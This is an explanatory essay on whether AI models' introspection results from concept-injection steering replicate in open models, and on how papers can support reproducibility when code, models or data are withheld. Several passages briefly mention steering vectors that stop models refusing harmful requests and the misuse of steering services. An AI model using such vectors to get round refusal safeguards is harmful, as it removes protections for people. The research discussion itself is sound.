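Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) mainly used Gemma 3 27B in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. At an injection strength of 2, the model reported 10.8 per cent of injections, with no false alarms. At strength 4, the paper's figures for two groups of concepts imply a rate of about 37 per cent, so an outsider who misjudged the strength by a factor of two would get a very different result. This rebuild is not independent, because Lindsey co-wrote the paper. But the team has released its code, which is probably the best evidence outsiders have of how he meant the original method to be implemented.

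Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested whether models can learn to detect steering. Before training, their seven open models detected at most 8.1 per cent of injections. After training, the best one detected 95.5 per cent. The low rates before training don't contradict the other studies, because the team steered only the last token of the prompt and used its own questions.

### A failure on the same model

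*Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes in 400 trials, although others had succeeded with the same model. Its author suspects that Claude succeeds because of something in Anthropic's training that Meta's lacks.

Lederman and Mahowald's results suggest a simpler explanation, that the author steered too late in the model. The author took "about two thirds" literally and steered at layer 84 of 126, then tried layers 70, 90 and 100. In the same model, Lederman and Mahowald got their best results at layer 30, about a quarter of the way through. At layer 80, the model named the right concept in only 0.7 per cent of coherent answers. At that rate, 400 trials would produce about three successes, and fewer if many answers were garbled, as they were here at higher strengths.

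The 400 trials also covered only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", and neither is among the 50 that produced Lindsey's 20 per cent figure. The author used weights compressed to 8 bits to save money, and acknowledges this could have affected the outcome. The code and graded answers are public, so others can check these explanations.

The table leaves out vgel's study, which measured probabilities instead of written answers. A dash means the study's text gives no single figure.

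| Study | Model | Layer | Strength | Reported an injection | Also named the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey | Claude Opus 4.1 | About two thirds | 2 | – | About 20% |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Qwen3-235B | 20 to 90 | 3.5 to 6 | 4 to 54%, by layer | 1 to 14%, by layer |
| Lederman and Mahowald | Llama 3.1 405B | 20 to 90 of 126 | 7 to 10 | 4 to 32%, by layer | 1 to 13%, by layer |
| Macar and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | 37 of 62 | 2 | 10.8% | 4.6% |
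| Fonseca Rivera and Africa | Seven models before training | About two thirds | – | 0 to 8% | – |
| bamdad | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | About 60% | 2 | – | 2.3% |
| *Emergent introspection does not replicate* | Llama 3.1 405B | 84 of 126 | 5 to 18 | – | 0% |

The 54 per cent figure for Qwen3-235B is best treated as approximate, because another passage in the same paper gives 36.6 per cent as the highest rate for nearly the same range of layers.

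### Does the model detect anything, or just answer "yes"?

Godet, a physicist who rebuilt the experiment on small open models, argued in *Introspection or confusion* that the effect was easy to reproduce but came from the noise created when strong steering disrupts a model's computation. Godet explains that strong steering pushes the gap between the scores for "yes" and "no" towards zero, which makes "yes" more likely whatever the question, even if the model would normally answer "no".

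Lindsey had tested whether injection makes Claude more likely to answer "yes" in general by asking it 20 unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater, and found that it did not. Lederman and Mahowald also found little general bias toward "yes", but they tried questions much closer to the original as well. When they asked Qwen whether another model had received an injection, at many layers it answered "yes" as often as when they asked about Qwen itself. At those layers, Qwen's "yes" answers about itself are no evidence that it detected anything.

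At other layers, Qwen reported its own injections more often than anything else, but it still made false reports. At layer 30 and strength 6, it claimed in 29 per cent of coherent answers to feel as though it had hands, and in 16 per cent it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. The 20 unrelated questions were evidently too easy a control, and nobody outside Anthropic can ask Claude the harder ones while steering it.

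Godet later designed a test without yes-or-no questions, in which he injected a concept into one of five sentences and asked the model which one. All five choices involve the same amount of noise, so a model that is merely confused should be right about a fifth of the time. Small models did better, but scored at chance when he asked which sentence they preferred. He had not expected the test to work and now thinks the models have some access to their internal states.

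It is therefore fairly well established that open models can detect an injection, but how often they do so is unsettled because the rate depends on the layer, the injection strength, the prompt and which answers count as detections.

### Does it identify the concept, or guess?

Lindsey's success rate combines detecting an injection with naming the concept. Lederman and Mahowald argue that only the detection is introspective. They think the model detects that something is wrong but not what it is, and names the right concept only because steering makes it talk about that concept anyway.

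Their most striking evidence is the pattern in the models' wrong answers. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong answers, 3,542 were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong answer, at 21.3 per cent. The other wrong answers tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, whatever concept the team had injected. If the models had partial access to the concept, one would expect some near misses, such as "river" for "ocean".

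They also found that they could change naming much more than detection. In one test, they replaced the model's first reply, "Ok.", with the name of the concept. This raised correct naming in Qwen by up to 17.7 percentage points and detection by up to 11.4, but the comparison is weak evidence because the model could copy the name from the text. In a better test, they stopped steering at the end of the question. Correct naming dropped sharply, as it should if steering during the answer supplies the word. bamdad saw a similar split in Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which claimed an injected thought in 47 per cent of injection trials but never named the right one.

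Macar and colleagues examined Gemma's internals and reached a partly similar conclusion. They found that detecting an injected concept and naming it rely on largely separate mechanisms, with naming in later layers. In the detection circuit, features that respond to the injection suppress other features that would otherwise make the model answer "no". But different concepts activate different injection-responsive features, so the circuit contains some information about the concept even if the model's answer doesn't use it.

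*Latent Introspection* gives stronger evidence that a model can really identify an injected concept. Like vgel, its team stopped steering before asking the question, and they could still partly tell from the model's choices which of nine concepts they had injected. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the earlier steering could have made the concept's name more probable without the model recognising anything. Training can also make models much better at naming concepts. Fonseca Rivera and Africa's best detector named 71.2 per cent of concepts it had not seen in training, but Lindsey's claim was about models without such training.

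None of this settles the question for Claude. Opus 4.1 did best on abstract nouns such as "justice" and "betrayal", which is hard to explain as lucky guesses at common, concrete words. Lederman and Mahowald's account, in which steering supplies the right word, explains it more easily, since steering may work better for some concepts than for others.

### What Anthropic could settle without releasing Claude

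Anthropic could clarify the unit of injection strength in one sentence and give the injection layer as an exact fraction of the model's depth. Other researchers would still have to search for settings on their own models, but they would know at what depth and strength the original team found the effect.

Publishing the answers would help readers more. The 50 answers at the best setting, each at most 100 tokens long, would fill about ten pages. Readers could count how often Claude reported an injection but named the wrong concept, and check whether it favoured "apple". They could also work out the rate among coherent answers, for a fair comparison with Lederman and Mahowald. For now, they have only hints. A version of Opus 4 that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals sometimes raised false alarms, most often naming "apple" and "elephant". With random vectors, the models named words such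 as "mirror" and "Pennsylvania", and Lindsey could find no pattern in them.

Two further checks need new runs on Claude. Anthropic could ask the questions about hands and other models under the original settings. It could also stop steering before the answer begins. If Claude still named the concept about as often after that change, steering during the answer could not be the source of the word.

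The dispute over the word "introspection" would remain. Lindsey sets four requirements. A model's report must be accurate, depend on the state it describes, and not come from reading its own output, and the model must represent the fact that it has the thought. He acknowledges that he has no direct evidence that the fourth is met. *Introspection or entropy* argues that current open models fail the last two. Lederman and Mahowald call detection introspective even if the model makes up the rest, and compare this with a 1977 theory that people do much the same when they explain their own behaviour.

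## What can stand in for code, models or data that are withheld?

Anthropic could answer many of the open questions about its two experiments without releasing Claude, and other companies are in a similar position. If a company publishes its model's answers, others can recount and regrade them. If it repeats the experiment on an open model, others can test the method. An outsider who reruns the original experiment can confirm the reported number. No single substitute does all three. Authors also often withhold more than their reason for secrecy requires.

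### Which reasons justify permanent secrecy?

Commercial secrecy is a good reason to keep a model's weights private for as long as the company sells access to it. It is a much weaker reason to withhold steering scripts, which mostly average activations and add a vector. Scripts that run only on internal software can still help readers, but how much depends on what that software hides. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) examined the code that the social network X has published for its recommendation system, about 615,000 lines, and found 13 places where code in active use depended on a model, service, list or setting missing from the release. In some places the logic was visible but its settings were not. For example, the code reduces the score of posts from accounts a user doesn't follow by a default factor of 0.75, which X can override. In other places readers could see only a call to an outside service.

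A steering script can have the same gaps. If it reads the steering strength from a private file, readers can see where the script uses the strength but not how large it is. If it calls an internal function named "steer", they don't know which tokens the company steered. The company can close both gaps by writing the values into the script and describing what each internal function does.

The risk of misuse can justify keeping a particular vector or set of answers private permanently. In item 11 of its checklist, NeurIPS asks whether the paper describes safeguards for data or models with a high risk of misuse. It suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters, and asks for a best-faith effort because effective safeguards are hard to design. The item covers only what authors release, so it doesn't require them to explain what they withheld. In its code of ethics, NeurIPS recommends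 similar safeguards and tells authors who expose a security flaw to follow the system owner's disclosure procedure, which normally means a delay while the owner fixes the flaw. It also asks authors who release artefacts to include the information others need to scrutinise them, such as software versions and hyperparameters.

Two steering papers interpret item 11 differently. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) answers "N/A" because it releases only steering code and uses existing models and datasets. *Memory Inception* (2026) also releases code, along with evaluation scripts and benchmark materials, but answers "Yes". It explains that the release does not include a ready-to-use service for hidden steering, and recommends access control, logging and human review for sensitive steering artefacts. Both answers are defensible, since the question mentions only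 data and models, but readers can learn from the longer one what is missing and why.

A paper that withholds material for safety reasons should withhold only what could be dangerous. For example, a vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests may be dangerous to release, but the paper can still report the number of test questions. Withholding the vector also achieves little if the model is open and the paper prints the prompts, because anyone can recompute it by averaging the model's activations on those prompts.

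Licences and privacy can justify withholding raw data permanently, for instance if a team built its vector from real user conversations. The team could still write artificial prompts of the same kind, build a second vector from them and report how well each works. A licence on the data does not justify withholding the scripts.

File size justifies leaving out only the bulkiest files. Suppose the model in the imaginary flattery study has a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, stored in two bytes each. The study produced 600 answers, half of them steered. If each is 200 tokens long, recording the stream at all 32 layers takes:

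600 × 200 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 31 gigabytes

The steering vector takes up about 8 kilobytes, and the text of all the answers about half a megabyte. NeurIPS accepts up to 100 megabytes of supplementary material, so both would fit.

Authors who promise to release their code after acceptance are asking only for a delay. Fear that a rival will use the code first doesn't justify withholding it from NeurIPS reviewers, who must keep it confidential. Authors could also print a hash of the code in the paper. This wouldn't guarantee the code's release, but it would let readers check that any code released later is the version the authors had at submission. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if anyone alters a single character, so readers can compute it again from the released code and compare the two.

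### The dispute over Google's breast-cancer system

A 2020 dispute in *Nature* tested several of these reasons. Researchers at Google had reported that their AI system outperformed radiologists at detecting breast cancer in some settings. They did not release the training code, which they said had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They argued that their written description was detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with publicly available software.

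Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues (2020) checked that claim in *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. Google's system combined three neural networks, and the critics looked for six training settings for each, such as the learning rate and batch size. Of the 16 settings that applied, eight were missing from Google's description and one was unclear. The description also lacked the settings for the random changes made to the training images, so it was much less complete than Google's researchers believed.

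Haibe-Kains and colleagues suggested substitutes for the material Google withheld, and wrote that without such substitutes the paper became "a promotion of a closed technology". Google could have released code that depended on internal tools along with its documentation, and used a small artificial or public dataset to show how the system processed images. If licences prevented it from sharing the scans, it could have published the system's predictions with the correct diagnoses, so that others could redo the statistics. At the very least, it should have let some independent investigators see the data and verify the analysis.

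McKinney, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2020) responded for Google in the same issue with *Reply to: Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence*. They agreed that transparency is important but argued that releasing patient data widely changes the balance of risks and benefits for patients. They wrote that unrestricted access to the system could put patients, doctors and developers at risk, because nobody had settled who is liable for errors by medical AI. They also warned that attackers could potentially infer properties of the training data from a model's weights.

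These are good reasons not to publish the scans, and reasonable ones not to publish the trained model. The critics suggested differential privacy, a family of techniques that limit what a model reveals about any one person, but applying it could have meant retraining the system. The critics had the stronger case on code and settings, because none of Google's three arguments justifies leaving out a learning rate, and they hardly apply to training scripts, which cannot diagnose anyone by themselves.

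Sharing code remained uncommon in the field after the dispute. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, found that only 65 of 371 studies (17.5 per cent) shared any of their code, publicly or on request. The share was 15.8 per cent for studies from 2017 to 2023, which implies 19 per cent for the later ones. Researchers at Google have also worked with outside institutions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reported tests at several centres, and two members of that team had signed the 2020 reply. Such tests can show whether a system works in practice, but they can't replace a description of how its developers trained it.

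In a steering study, the private part is usually the model rather than the data. Publishing every answer, with and without steering, is the equivalent of publishing predictions with diagnoses.

### Access to the model, or to one like it

The strongest substitute for private weights is a service that lets outsiders intervene on the model without downloading it. Such services already exist for open models, including NDIF, which researchers use through the nnsight software. In its 2026 reproducibility challenge, BlackboxNLP suggested using NDIF and nnsight to test methods.

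A company could offer a far more limited service that lets users choose one of the study's vectors, set the layer and strength, type a question and receive the steered answer. They could then repeat the original trials, try random vectors of the same length, or ask Claude the harder control questions that Lederman and Mahowald asked Qwen. To let users test how the vectors were built, the service could also compute a vector from their own prompts and apply it without displaying it. Outsiders could then check nearly the whole method without seeing any activations.

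Such a service costs money to run, and people could misuse it to steer a model away from refusing. The company could limit access to registered researchers, which NeurIPS considers an acceptable restriction. The company would also have to keep the same version of the model running, or the service would eventually be as little use for checking the paper as a retired judge model.

A company can repeat its experiment on an open model, which is cheaper and discloses nothing about the private one. This doesn't confirm the original number, but it can expose mistakes if the company uses the same script for both models, changing only the model's name and settings. Other people can then run the script and look for faults that would have affected both results, such as the wrong transcoder input that Jacopin found in his own code.

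The company should publish the open-model result even if steering had no effect. Teams that also found no effect in the same model would then know that their result was probably not a mistake. Several groups rebuilt the rhyme experiment on open models without knowing whether Anthropic's version would have worked on them.

A competitor with a model of similar size could also repeat the experiment. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, mention a precedent from physics. CERN operates two independent detectors, ATLAS and CMS, partly so that each team can replicate the other's results. Rival AI companies have little reason to cover up each other's mistakes but may be too eager to find them, so a company that reports a failed replication should publish its own materials.

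### Vectors, raw outputs and test values

If the model is open, releasing the steering vector without the code is very useful, because other teams can inject it with their own scripts. If the model is private, they can't use the vector in any other model, but its length and its angles to other vectors are still informative. A company can publish these as a table of inner products. For vectors *v* and *w*:

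length of *v* = √(*v* · *v*)

cosine similarity = (*v* · *w*) / (‖*v*‖ ‖*w*‖)

For the 50 concepts in Anthropic's injection experiment, the table would have 50 rows and 50 columns. It would show only that Claude's residual stream has at least as many dimensions as there are linearly independent vectors, not its exact width. Readers could check whether the concepts that Claude named most often simply had the longest vectors. If so, stronger injections could explain why Claude did best on abstract nouns such as "justice".

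Raw outputs are the most useful substitute relative to the effort of releasing them. A good file has one row per trial, with the question, layer, steering strength, full answer and judge's verdict. Readers can regrade the answers and look for patterns in the mistakes, but they can't tell whether the company steered the model as described or published every trial. A company that ran 500 trials and released the best 300 could still produce an internally consistent file. Committing to the questions and the number of trials in advance would make this selection easier to detect.

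Pseudocode describes a program in a mixture of ordinary language and programming notation. It can be as ambiguous as a written description, but authors can remove most of the ambiguity by adding a small example with its correct result.

Suppose a flattery prompt has two tokens with activations (1, 0) and (3, 4), and a candour prompt has two tokens with activations (0, 0). The model's current activation is (10, 0), and the steering strength is 2. The result depends on how the reader interprets the recipe:

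| Interpretation | Steered activation |
|---|---|
| Read the last token, keep the vector's length | (16, 8) |
| Read the last token, rescale the vector to length 1 | (11.2, 1.6) |
| Average over tokens, keep the vector's length | (14, 4) |
| Average over tokens, rescale the vector to length 1 | (11.4, 1.4) |

If the paper gives (16, 8) as the correct result, only one of these interpretations fits. An example like this would have shown which unit of steering strength the concept-injection experiment used. Authors should produce the values by running their actual code on the small example, because values worked out by hand from the formula show only what they believe the code does.

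### Reruns by a third party, and proof that a run took place

A company can also let independent researchers rerun the experiment on its premises. They could read the scripts, request a random-direction control and look at the runs the paper left out. CODECHECK is a similar existing scheme for published code, in which an independent person reruns the computation and issues a certificate.

For a steering study, the certificate should list the claims that the checkers tested and say whether they used the company's code or wrote their own. The checkers must also be free to publish failed checks. Generating a few hundred short answers takes little computing, so most of the effort is likely to go into arranging access. Everyone else still has to trust the checkers, which is harder if the company chose and paid them.

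Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, propose signed records of each run to reduce the need for trust. To show how easy it is to invent results, they print two plausible tables, both fake, and ask readers to pick the real one.

To use K-Veritas, a researcher adds a short prefix to the command that starts the experiment. The tool then saves the program's printed output, computes hashes of its source files and measures processor and memory use every second. At the end, it combines everything into a single 64-character hash and sends only that hash to a separate service, which signs it with a key that the researcher never holds. If anyone later changes a digit in the record, the signature no longer matches. In one public example, the record shows that training a small language model took 2 hours and 23 minutes and ended with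 a validation loss of 1.1907.

This could suit companies because the service never receives their data or results. They can also leave private files out of the published record and include only the files' hashes. Keita and Homan's least demanding version would have a company disclose only final results, times, software versions and random seeds.

A valid signature shows that the reported numbers came from a program that ran but, like a rerun, doesn't show that the program did what the paper describes. The service also counts failed and interrupted runs, which makes it harder to run an experiment 20 times and report only the best result. But a script that tries 160 combinations of layer and strength counts as one run, so the count helps only if the script prints the result for every combination.

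The more serious weakness is that anyone who controls the computer's operating system can give K-Veritas false readings, as Keita and Homan acknowledge. A student on a university cluster usually doesn't have that control, but a company that runs its own machines does. The protection is therefore weakest for company experiments, which are also the hardest for outsiders to check in other ways. Specialised hardware could make this tampering harder, but its use in K-Veritas is still only planned.

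Keita and Homan respond that perfect security isn't necessary. Someone can now fake a result with only a text editor, but with signed records they would have to run real computations or tamper with the operating system. Keita and Homan also address the objection that a single signing service could gain too much power over which results count as legitimate. They propose having several independent services and having conferences treat a signature as one piece of evidence rather than a condition for believing a result. That last safeguard fits poorly with their long-term goal of letting conferences reject unsigned empirical papers without review.

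### A reproducibility statement in three layers

Most papers say only whether their code is available. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) offers a more informative example. It tests whether a steering strength chosen in ordinary chat has the same effect when the model works as an agent with tools, and its reproducibility statement separates three things a reader might want to do.

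| Task | Possible with the released files? |
|---|---|
| Recompute the paper's numbers from the saved results | Yes, with the released code |
| Regenerate the saved results | Only partly, because some of the underlying records and activations are too large to release |
| Regenerate the models' answers | No, the reader has to run the models again |

An appendix specifies which of these tasks each artefact supports, and the release lists the exact revision of every model. Pinto also says which text he withheld and why. In part of the study he steered models away from refusing requests, and he did not want to publish what they wrote. He released the same records without the text but with every value his calculations use. According to Pinto, these records reproduce the main table exactly, including its error bars.

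Letting others recompute a paper's numbers is worthwhile, though it is a modest test. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) cites evidence that about a quarter of articles contain non-trivial coding errors, even in fields that require authors to share data and code. It treats rerunning the analysis as the minimum and proposes that authors make stronger causal claims only when others can verify more of the work.

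Removing the text prevents readers from grading the answers again. Pinto himself reports that a measure he had called "length-controlled" turned out to be correlated with answer length. Readers would need the missing text to try a different measure on the original answers, but they can generate new answers because the models are open.

Outsiders can't check a private model's answers if the company withholds them for safety reasons, so the company should offer something more. It could let a few vetted researchers read the answers, or have a second judge model grade them and publish both judges' verdicts.

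### Who would do the checking?

Researchers get little credit for checking other people's work, and several conferences have tried to change this. NeurIPS made the long-running Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge an official track for 2026, according to its *Call for Reproducibility Papers*. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* must accept each paper before the organisers select it for presentation at the conference in December. The organisers welcome successful, partial and failed replications.

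The track has two limitations for steering research. It covers papers from leading machine-learning conferences and journals, so it appears to exclude studies that a company publishes only on its own website. It also recommends sharing code but doesn't require it, so a team could report that someone else's result failed to reproduce while keeping its own scripts private.

BlackboxNLP's *Call for Papers* does not limit where the original study appeared. Its special track, for which Jacopin wrote his study of rhyme planning, accepts papers of up to six pages that retest established interpretability results. The organisers encourage random baselines, effect sizes and tests on other models and datasets, and note that retests are usually hard to publish. Six pages is enough to test one claim carefully, and the short length may encourage people to try.

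López-Moreno and colleagues would rather attach the check to the original paper. Under their proposal, independent researchers could submit a verification report to the journal at any time after publication. If reviewers accepted the report, the original paper would receive a badge, either "reproduced" (with the authors' code) or "replicated" (without it), in the ACM's terms. Having an AI agent translate the authors' code into another language would not count as replication. Reviewers would also assess reports of failure, and the original authors could respond. López-Moreno and colleagues suggest a six-month trial in which a journal invites checks of five to ten papers.

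López-Moreno and colleagues expect objections that the scheme would create work for editors, that people might set up "verification mills" to sell fake reports, and that some checkers might harass authors for materials they have said they can't share. They advise such checkers to choose another paper. This is sensible for an individual, but if everyone did it, the papers with the most withheld material would get the least scrutiny.

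The badges would also do little for studies of private models. Nobody outside the company could earn a "reproduced" badge for the rhyme experiment, and results on Gemma would not count as replicating a number measured on Claude. Partial verifications don't qualify either, so Jacopin's finding that one of three claims generalised would receive no badge.

Formal checks that depend on volunteers can also fall short. Keita and Homan cite a study of nearly 750 machine-learning papers at four security conferences. Only 40 per cent came with artefacts, and 44 per cent of those artefacts ran successfully. Introducing committees to evaluate artefacts made no statistically significant difference to how many were available or how many worked.

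*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) proposes a platform that would suit partial results better. The paper describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third paper later showed that both were partly right, but that differences in method had made them impossible to compare. The platform would be a permanent place for criticism, negative results and unfinished replications, where researchers could also develop shared guidelines. It would link each claim to its evidence and alert people who follow the claim if that evidence turns out to be wrong.

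Much of the work on Anthropic's concept-injection experiment appeared in blog posts, which are easy to miss and can disappear. López-Moreno and colleagues report that some links between papers and code were permanently lost when Papers with Code, a site that listed independent implementations of published methods, closed in mid-2025.

The platform has no users yet, and Lan and colleagues admit that researchers currently have little incentive to contribute. They hope that public profiles listing people's reviews and replications will help, because researchers could show them to employers as programmers show their public code. This will work only if employers take the profiles seriously. Some critics worry that formal standards would restrict research or give a false impression of rigour. Lan and colleagues respond that the guidelines should set only minimum requirements, stay open to revision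 and never be the final test of a paper's quality.

If a company withholds its model, a platform could keep a public list of questions that only the company can answer, such as which unit of steering strength it used, and record whether the company has answered them. The platform cannot give outsiders access to the model itself.
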